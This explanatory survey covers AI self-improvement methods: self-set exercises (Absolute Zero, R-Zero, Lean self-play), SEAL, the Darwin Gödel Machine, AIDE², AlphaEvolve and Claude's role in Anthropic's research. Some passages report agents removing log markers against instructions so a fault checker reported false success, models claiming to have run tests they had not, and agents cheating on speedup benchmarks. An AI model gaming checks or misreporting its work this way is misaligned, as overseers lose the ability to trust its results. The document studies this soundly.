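In the smaller experiment, where the writing model had seen less text, the figure was 15.1 percent. A better model therefore wrote better training material, which repeated improvement would require. But the published experiments stop after one round, so they don't show whether the improved model could write documents that improve the next one. Zitong Yang, who later made the method part of his thesis on continually self-improving AI, considers it a way to reduce a model's dependence on human data. The method still depends on a fixed collection of human writing, which contains a limited number of links to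 learn. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned all the information it can, further self-training only teaches it to imitate itself.

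## Models that set their own exercises

DeepSeek-R1-Zero practised on problems that people had collected. In 2025, two research teams had models write the problems too. In Absolute Zero, one language model proposes programming exercises and solves them, and a computer finds the answers by running the code. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions for another, and the second copy's most common answer counts as correct. Both systems improved their starting models, but the answers R-Zero counted as correct became less accurate with every round, and its scores eventually fell.

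### One round of Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds every exercise from a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add one, so the input 3 gives the output 7. Each exercise hides one of these parts, and the model must predict the output, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from a description and several input-output pairs.

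A round has four steps:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier exercises and writes a new one that differs from them.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give a different output the second time.
3. The model attempts the exercise several times, and Python checks each attempt. If the task is to find an input, any input that produces the right output counts.
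4. Reinforcement learning adjusts one set of weights for both roles, making correct solutions and useful exercises more likely.

The researchers gave the model one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged. They say the model could have started without it.

The model doesn't need to know the answer to an exercise it sets, because Python computes it. The generation–verification gap therefore comes from Python rather than the model's own judgement, so it doesn't necessarily close as training continues.

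To reward the model for setting exercises, the system uses the share $s$ of its attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward rises with the difficulty of the exercise but drops to zero if the model fails every attempt. If the model's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. With ten attempts, this is highest when $p$ is about 23 percent. The average reward for an exercise that the model solves 1 percent of the time is only 0.09, because all ten attempts usually fail.

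### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method for subjects in which no program can check the answers, although they tried it on mathematics. They start with two copies of the same base model, a challenger and a solver, and train them in turn with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero:

1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The challenger earns the most when exactly half of the answers agree with the most common one. It earns less for questions worded like others in the same batch. Only the challenger's weights change in this step.
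2. The challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The solver answers each ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers match the label.
3. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

Before the penalty for repetition, the challenger's reward is $1 - 2|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. Huang and colleagues made the reward highest at $\hat{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ because right-or-wrong rewards vary most there, and they cite theoretical work that links this variation to how much the solver can still learn.

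| Successful attempts out of ten | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero, a "successful" attempt is one that gives the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Absolute Zero against human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary one and one specialised in code. They compared them with models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems, including Open-Reasoner-Zero for mathematics and AceCoder for programming. The scores are averages over three programming tests and six mathematics tests, with one attempt per problem:

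| | Human-written problems | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B** | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Coder** | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder (rule-based reward) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

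Absolute Zero's coding version beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points overall, which is the paper's headline result. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary model, and when Absolute Zero did too, it was 1.8 points behind. Absolute Zero's own exercises were therefore about as useful as several thousand human-written problems, but less useful than 57,000.

The gains in mathematics are surprising because Absolute Zero practised only on code. Some of them may come from drawing out ability the model already had, since Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for training on human-written problems.

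Larger models gained more. The coding versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests resembling the training exercises, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

Learning to set better exercises contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model only for solving exercises, its overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they also rewarded it for setting them. Most of the improvement came from practice on exercises that the model could already write.

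### R-Zero round by round

Huang and colleagues report averages over seven mathematics tests:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Trained on an untrained challenger's questions | 44.4 | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| After one round | 48.1 | 53.4 | 27.8 |
| After two rounds | 48.4 | 53.8 | 28.2 |
| After three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 | 29.3 |

The two Qwen models made more than three-quarters of their gain in the first round. In a longer run, the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 46.5 after a fourth round, still above its starting score. Smaller models declined sooner, and one with 0.6 billion parameters did best after a single round.

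R-Zero supplemented human data in these experiments rather than replacing it. A model trained with both R-Zero and a labelled set of mathematics problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled set alone. The researchers describe R-Zero as useful preparation for training on labelled data.

The solver's improvement has to be measured on a fixed outside test, not by its training rewards, because the challenger keeps adjusting the difficulty of the questions. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the solver's reward drops sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrives.

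### Why the labels became less accurate

To find out how many of R-Zero's labels were right, Huang and colleagues compared them with answers from stronger models. GPT-4o answered 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and Google's Gemini judged a separate sample:

| Round | Labels right, according to GPT-4o | Labels right, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
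| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | not reported | 42% |

The two judges disagree about the level, and either could be wrong about a hard question, but both show a steep fall.

Majority voting makes such a fall likely because, like other rewards for agreement, it teaches the solver a mistake whenever the solver's most common answer is wrong. In R-Zero, if five of ten answers agree, the challenger earns the full reward and the question passes the filter, even if those five are wrong.

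Wrong labels become more common as the solver improves. Once nine out of ten of the solver's answers to a question agree, the filter discards the question as too easy, although its label is probably right. To keep earning rewards, the challenger has to find questions on which the solver's answers still disagree, and these tend to be harder. The solver from the first round got 59 percent of the first round's questions right but only 47 percent of the third round's.

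Voting is also much less reliable on hard questions. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If each attempt is right 80 percent of the time, a vote among ten attempts is right 98 percent of the time, counting a tie as half right. If each attempt is right 60 percent of the time, the vote is right 73 percent of the time. If each attempt is right 40 percent of the time, the vote is right only 27 percent of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

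*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measured the same problem in questions about videos, where running a program gives the true answer. Majority voting would have mislabelled 52.5 percent of 7,420 questions. On 14.8 percent, all eight of the model's attempts gave the same wrong answer, so even requiring a unanimous vote would have mislabelled them.

Incorrect labels may not fully explain R-Zero's decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71 percent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49 percent were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that model collapse may also contribute.

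They also tried using one set of weights for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. Label accuracy fell to 33 percent by the third round, and the model's scores declined after the first round. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. In Absolute Zero, such overconfidence can't corrupt the answers, because Python supplies them.

### Simulators from a weaker model

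A model may not need to be very capable to write useful exercises if a program guarantees the answers. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, tested this on causal reasoning. Their exercises use small simulators, programs in which some variables influence others. In one simulator, a drug might activate a blocker that shrinks a tumour. The model has to work out what would happen if someone changed the dose, or what would have happened to a particular patient who had received a different one. Running the altered program gives the answer. The training exercises used meaningless variable names so that the model couldn't rely on medical knowledge.

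The researchers had GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each write 180 sets of simulators. The simulators grew one variable at a time, and a program checked their structure after each addition. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the Qwen model on each collection, moving from simulators with two variables to those with eight and keeping only the model's correct solutions.

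All three copies improved by similar amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from exercises it wrote itself as from exercises written by a far stronger model. Astorga and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model writing the simulators was not yet the main limit on learning, at least for small simulators with meaningless variables.

They call the result one-step bootstrapping. The improved model did not write a second collection, so the experiment didn't test whether better causal reasoning leads to better simulators. Transfer was also limited. In a related experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5's simulators rose from 15 to 39 percent on new simulators with meaningless variables, close to GPT-5.5's 45 percent. On medical simulators it rose from 18 to 31 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 61 percent.

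### Two hundred rounds in Lean

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind for much longer. They started with 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Their starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had already trained extensively to write such proofs. Copies of the model filled three roles. For every unsolved problem, a conjecturer wrote a simpler, related one. A solver attempted each problem eight times, and Lean checked the proofs. A guide scored the new problem for relevance and clarity.

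The conjecturer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by $1-s$, where $s$ was the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded. The reward was zero for problems that the solver never solved and for the easiest 30 percent of each batch.

The guide was meant to prevent a failure that mostly hadn't appeared in shorter experiments. Without it, the conjecturer eventually began making problems suitably difficult by joining many statements with "or" in their conclusions. Such problems came to make up more than 80 percent of its output, compared with under 10 percent of the original problems. The solver had more solvable problems to practise on but made less progress on the original ones. When the conjecturer also had no access to the unsolved problems, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

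With all three roles in place, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model had four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds of training. The loop also beat ordinary reinforcement learning and repeated sampling with the same small model, which is a fairer comparison. Of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, the loop solved almost 10 percent, although it had made about twice as many attempts by then. Solving these problems is better evidence of capability gain than higher scores on single attempts.

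The gains still slowed. The curve the researchers fitted to their results levels off at 67.1 percent of problems solved, 7 percent above the level they projected for reinforcement learning alone. Without the guide, the projected level was 65.5 percent. These projections could be wrong, but they do not suggest that each round would make the next more productive indefinitely.

### Why AlphaZero could start from nothing

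AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It began with random moves and no human games, and surpassed the best earlier programs. Zhao and colleagues present Absolute Zero as a similar approach to reasoning, but several features of Go make self-play easier than it is in reasoning.

The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can score a game between two superhuman players as easily as one between beginners. The labels therefore don't get worse as the players improve.

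A program can also learn from every game of Go from the start, because even two players who move at random will produce a winner, and training can favour the winner's moves. A model that can't prove a theorem may fail 10,000 times without a single success to learn from. Because the opponent in Go is always a recent version of the player, the difficulty also adjusts automatically, and AlphaZero needed no separate reward for setting suitable exercises.

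AlphaZero also used search to find better moves than its network would choose alone. It searched through possible continuations before each move, then trained the network to choose the moves that the search selected.

Finally, R-Zero and Absolute Zero practise on exercises that may have little to do with what people want a model to do. Game-playing systems avoided this problem because they practised the games they were meant to win.

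Parts of mathematics and programming share the reliable scoring, but not the other advantages:

| Task | What decides success | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a statement in Lean | Lean checks every step | Whether the statement is worth proving, or means what its author intended |
| Predicting a program's output or finding an input | Running the program | Whether the exercise teaches anything useful |
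| Writing code to pass a set of tests | Running the tests | Whether the tests cover every case |
| Writing a proof in ordinary language | A person's or model's judgement | Whether the judge missed a mistake |
| Designing software that people find useful | People's experience of using it | How to measure success quickly enough for training |

Even in Lean, the problem statements need outside checking. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, and removed about a third that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable because of translation errors.

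*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines how far self-play could go in formal mathematics. It treats theorems as a network in which those with similar meanings are linked. If the network is well enough connected, a conjecturer that moves from theorem to theorem at random can help the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. That growth is in the number of theorems, which could include endless minor variations, so the paper also proposes a measure of diversity and a conjecturer designed to increase it.

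### How close this comes to bootstrapping

These systems come closer to bootstrapping than ordinary self-training does, because the model can write the problems as well as attempt them. Absolute Zero and R-Zero also run without human correction, a condition Yang and colleagues set for self-improvement.

Bailey and colleagues also compared a conjecturer that continued to learn with one whose weights stayed fixed. The solver soon mastered the fixed conjecturer's problems and ran out of useful practice, while the learning conjecturer kept setting useful problems. Getting better at setting problems therefore helped the model get better at solving them. This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, because the loop improved one of the abilities that produced its later gains. But the gains levelled off, and the guide, the training method and the Lean checker stayed the same.

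People supplied a great deal before each loop began. All of these models had learned language, mathematics and code from human writing during pretraining. Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of exercise and wrote the rewards. Huang and colleagues prompted R-Zero's challenger to write questions that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve. Bailey and colleagues provided the target problems and wrote the guide's instructions. They revised those instructions by looking for flaws in the conjecturer's output during a long test run. They expect a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the model would also have to learn which exercises are worth setting.

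## Systems that edit their own weights or code

The models in Absolute Zero and R-Zero wrote their own exercises, but researchers decided how the models would learn from them. Some experimental systems make part of that decision themselves. In SEAL, a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning and sometimes chooses the training settings. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model rewrites the software around it while its weights stay fixed.

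### SEAL's two loops

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads something new and produces a "self-edit", which contains text to train on, training settings, or both. The researchers compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. SEAL goes further than ordinary self-training by training a copy of the model on each self-edit and measuring whether the copy does better.

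For new facts, the inner loop has three steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes the reward for the self-edit.

The outer loop uses these rewards to make the model better at writing self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO but found the training unstable. They chose a simpler method. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the software tests each one three times, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the best one for each passage. In symbols, with $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ rounds:

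$$\theta' = \text{FineTune}(\theta_t,\ \text{self-edit}) \qquad\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{FineTune}(\theta_t,\ \text{best self-edits})$$

The first equation describes an update that puts the facts of one passage into a temporary copy of the model. The second describes an update to the model that the researchers keep, and this update teaches the model to write good study notes.

### Results on facts and puzzles

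The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 974 questions about 200 passages that it had not seen during the outer loop. The questions came from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages with questions and answers. The model had to answer from memory:

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passages only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
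| Passages and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passages alone taught the model almost nothing, but training on restatements of their content helped a good deal. The outer loop raised accuracy by another 7.3 points when the model trained on one passage at a time. The resulting accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with GPT-4.1's notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of this size. When the model trained on all 200 passages together, the outer loop added 2.8 points.

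The second test used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, chose its training settings from a list of options. It could make extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids, and it set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After the outer loop, 72.5 percent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before.

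The 72.5 percent is 29 out of 40 self-edits, five for each of eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. One configuration designed by people solved all of them, so the model may have learned a good default more than how to suit its training to each puzzle.

By one measure, SEAL got better at producing improvements. Before the outer loop, the model's notes on a single passage raised its score by 6.2 points more than the passage alone did, and afterwards by 13.5 points more. But the facts the model learned from one passage did not help it write better notes on the next, and the researchers report diminishing returns after two rounds of the outer loop. Asking the model for longer notes also raised its scores, without any training.

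### Forgetting and the obstacles to continual learning

A model that keeps learning after release has to retain what it learned earlier. To test this, Zweiger and colleagues gave a model a series of passages, updated its weights after each one, and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually but never collapsed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model stores many facts in the same weights, and an ordinary update doesn't protect the old facts when it adds new ones.

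Even slow forgetting puts a ceiling on what a model can accumulate. Suppose that each update erases 2 percent of what every earlier update taught. Half of any lesson is gone after 34 further updates. However many updates the model receives, it never holds more than 50 updates' worth of material, because

$$1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{0.02} = 50$$

The outer loop also takes a lot of compute, because the only way to grade a self-edit is to fine-tune a model on it. Grading one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 takes about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. At 30 seconds each, the same two processors would take about five years to grade the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero wrote.

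Cost is less of an obstacle once the outer loop is finished. A service that learned a million documents a day, at 30 to 45 seconds each, would need roughly 350 to 520 such pairs of processors. A large company could afford that for a 7-billion-parameter model, though a frontier model would cost far more.

It is harder to tell whether an update helped when there are no questions to test the model on. SEAL's training passages came with human-written questions and answers, but a document that a user uploads does not. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the document is still in its context. Anything the model missed or misunderstood would then affect both the notes it trains on and the questions used to test it.

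The model's control over its own learning is also narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers data or rewrites the scaffold. But in both SEAL and the follow-up, the model chooses only training data and settings, and people specify the rule that turns these into new weights.

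Companies have found ways around some of these problems. Cursor, for example, pools data from many users for its frequent updates to Composer and releases an update only if it passes tests. For facts about one user or one project, a memory file is usually simpler than changing the weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose their SQuAD passages because the base model understands them well when it can read them, and reading a saved passage doesn't erase anything the model has already learned.

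### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a simple coding agent made up of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent can edit its own code as it would any other software project.

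Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent examines logs of its own failures on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent still runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

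The chance of picking an agent as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. In a rough version of this rule, an agent that scores 40 percent and has four children gets a weight of $0.40/4 = 0.10$, while one that scores 30 percent and has one child gets 0.30. The archive matters because a change may help only later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, did worse than their own parents.

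Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the editing. The best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench problems it tried, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 problems used during the search, but from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore came from picking the agent that happened to do best on those 50 problems.

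The remaining gain transferred to another test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. Its changes were sensible software engineering that let it view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single string, and make several attempts at a problem before having a model choose the best. With the last change, a model that solves a problem in only some of its attempts can more often submit a correct answer. This is elicitation by the scaffold, and it uses more computing power per problem.

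### Whether better agents were better editors

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that writes better code in general will write better changes to itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the original agent, which never changed, did all the editing. The agents it edited improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system continued to improve. This is fairly direct evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements.

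Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement, so their system chooses which agents to build on by how well those agents' descendants perform. People still designed that selection rule, and Zhang and colleagues likewise fixed the rules of their archive so that the agents couldn't change them.

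The system also got around a check. Language models sometimes write that they have run a tool, such as a set of tests, when they have not. Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes on its page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* an attempt to have the system fix this fault. A program looked for the fault using special markers in the agents' logs. Some agents removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the program reported success although the fault remained. As with Composer's broken commands, the score went up because the measurement stopped working. An agent that can edit its own logging code has more ways to cause this than a model that can only write answers.

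### AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to agents that do machine learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code within a fixed dollar budget that covers both the model's tokens and running the code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if it earns a higher average grade across a set of tasks.

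The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop grades it on data it never sees. This makes cheating less useful, because a trick that inflates only the visible score doesn't improve an agent's chance of being selected. The budget is fixed, so an agent can't win simply by using more resources.

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites, and the system accepted seven of them. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

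Seven successive records sound like steady progress, but luck alone can set many records. If 100 agents were all equally good and their grades differed only by chance, the $k$th agent would have a 1 in $k$ chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the expected number of new records would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. The final agent, AIDE85, beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the production agent. But progress was uneven, since AIDE47, an earlier version named after the step that produced it, did better than AIDE85 on two of the four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run.

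Most of the changes concerned how to spend a limited budget. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every prompt. AIDE85 alternates among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, using a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

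where $\bar{x}_i$ is the strategy's average score so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. The second term favours neglected strategies. After 40 tries, a strategy with an average of 0.7 over 30 tries has a value of about 1.2, while one with an average of 0.5 over five tries has a value of about 1.7 and goes next. AIDE85 also replaced the full history with short summaries, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left money for more attempts.

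The new agents cheated less on a task that had not been part of the run, which was to write faster code for graphics processors. Cheating meant producing a speedup that showed up in an isolated test but not in real use. The starting agent cheated in 21 of 38 test cases (55 percent), the production agent in 15 (39 percent) and AIDE85 in 12 (32 percent). Srikanth and colleagues do not know which changes reduced the cheating. A rule against picking solutions with a luckily high score seemed to be a safeguard, but it never changed a choice.

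### Weco's scale of self-improvement

In July 2026, when it announced AIDE², Weco also published a scale for such systems. iCompaas' *RSI Lab* reproduces its four levels:

| Level | Name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delegation | The system runs its own research loop but improves more slowly than people could improve it |
| 1 | Net positive | It improves itself more efficiently than people improve the same system by hand |
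| 2 | Ignition | It also gets better at improving itself |
| 3 | Inflection | Progress accelerates even with a fixed amount of effort |

Weco claims Level 1 for AIDE² and rates the Darwin Gödel Machine as probably Level 0. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco does not claim Level 2 and says the current system is not close to an intelligence explosion.

Even the Level 1 claim depends on what counts as the system. In the eight-day run, Weco's production agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting. The agents it rewrote used the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and each accepted version became the code that the next round edited. Because the production agent did the editing, the eight days built on the two years of human work that they are compared with. The new agents are also hard to interpret and to fit into a product, whereas the staff's version had to work as a product from the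 start.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for Level 2 directly. They ran the outer loop on AIDE47's code six times, three with AIDE47 as the editor and three with the production agent. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with AIDE47 and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and they say more runs would be prohibitively expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison gives some evidence that it had become a better improver, but this test leaves open whether AIDE² had.

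### What a fixed model can gain

Better software around a model removes failures that the software caused. Suppose an agent finds the right file and edits it cleanly half the time, and the model's reasoning about the problem is right 60 percent of the time. The agent then succeeds 30 percent of the time. Perfect tools would double that to 60 percent, and further work on the tools would add nothing.

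*Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026) reports on 105 runs at Scale AI in which one agent could edit any part of another. The edits helped where success depended on using tools and organising the work, but not where it depended on the model's reasoning.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also depend heavily on the underlying model. When Zhang and colleagues put other models into the best SWE-bench agent without further evolution, it scored 33 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the original simple agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored only 19 percent, slightly less than its predecessor, so the newer model's advantage appeared only with better tools.

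Repeated attempts can raise a system's success rate above the 60 percent in the example. If reasoning errors are independent across attempts and a test suite reliably identifies correct answers, three attempts with perfect tools would succeed $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94 percent, of the time. As in reinforcement learning, the limit then depends on which problems the model can solve at least once in many attempts and how reliably the verifier identifies correct answers.

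The test that guides the search also limits how far an agent can improve. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. An agent can reach this limit well before a perfect score. If it solves 38 percent of 50 problems, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the test can't reliably detect a 3-point change. The Cambridge researchers and their colleagues propose a method meant to overcome this limit. Srikanth and colleagues describe the method in the related-work section of the AIDE² paper as evolving the evaluators along with the agents.

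### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

A system with a fixed model can still help make the next model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, an initial program, and an evaluator that scores it. AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs from a database, has the models modify them, runs and scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database. It keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

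One of the programs Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve was part of the software that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers, and the software has to cut each multiplication into blocks that fit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the blocks. Google DeepMind reported that this made the multiplication 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

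The two figures imply a limit on this kind of gain. If the operation takes up a share $f$ of the training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19f$$

For the saving to equal 1 percent, $f$, the operation's share of training time, must be about 5 percent. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the operation instantaneous, it would have saved only that 5 percent. To save more, it would have to improve other parts of the process.

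Cutting 1 percent from a frontier training run saves a lot of money, but gains that small compound slowly. If each new Gemini helped cut another 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 generations. A shorter run also doesn't make the resulting model a better programmer unless Google spends the savings on something that does, such as more training or more experiments.

The AlphaEvolve paper describes the gains as moderate and says that the feedback loop to the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. It does not measure whether a Gemini model trained with the faster code made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement. A newer Gemini would probably do better, but mostly because of other changes Google's engineers had made in the meantime.

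## Claude's part in building the next Claude

AlphaEvolve sped up one part of the software that trains Gemini. At Anthropic, Claude helps with nearly all of the work that leads to the next Claude. Anthropic has published figures on this work, and METR has examined it from inside the company. Both describe AI speeding up a process that people still direct, though the size of the speedup is uncertain.

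### How one model's work reaches the next

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A model can help with any of these, and its help reaches the next model in four steps:

1. Researchers use the current model to write code, run experiments and look for faults.
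2. They put what works into the company's training code, data and methods.
3. The company trains a new model with them.
4. The researchers start using the new model, and the cycle begins again.

The cycle can continue before a model's public release. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. Some of those models were never released publicly.

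None of this changes Claude's own weights, and fine-tuning the deployed model on such work would miss most of the benefit. Suppose Claude discovers a better learning rate for pretraining. Fine-tuning Claude on this discovery would teach it to recommend that rate, whereas training a new model at that rate could make the new model better at everything. A company can use better reinforcement learning methods on a base model it already has, but that still takes a new training run and produces a new version. The pace of the loop therefore depends on training runs, each of which a company has to decide to start.

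### Anthropic's figures on code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic introduced Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. The rest of the code came from people and other software.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

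Even good code speeds up only part of an engineer's work, which limits the overall gain as it did for AlphaEvolve. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speedup when a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

An engineer who spends half the day writing code, and now does that part eight times as fast, works 1.78 times as fast overall. If the coding took no time, the engineer would be only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

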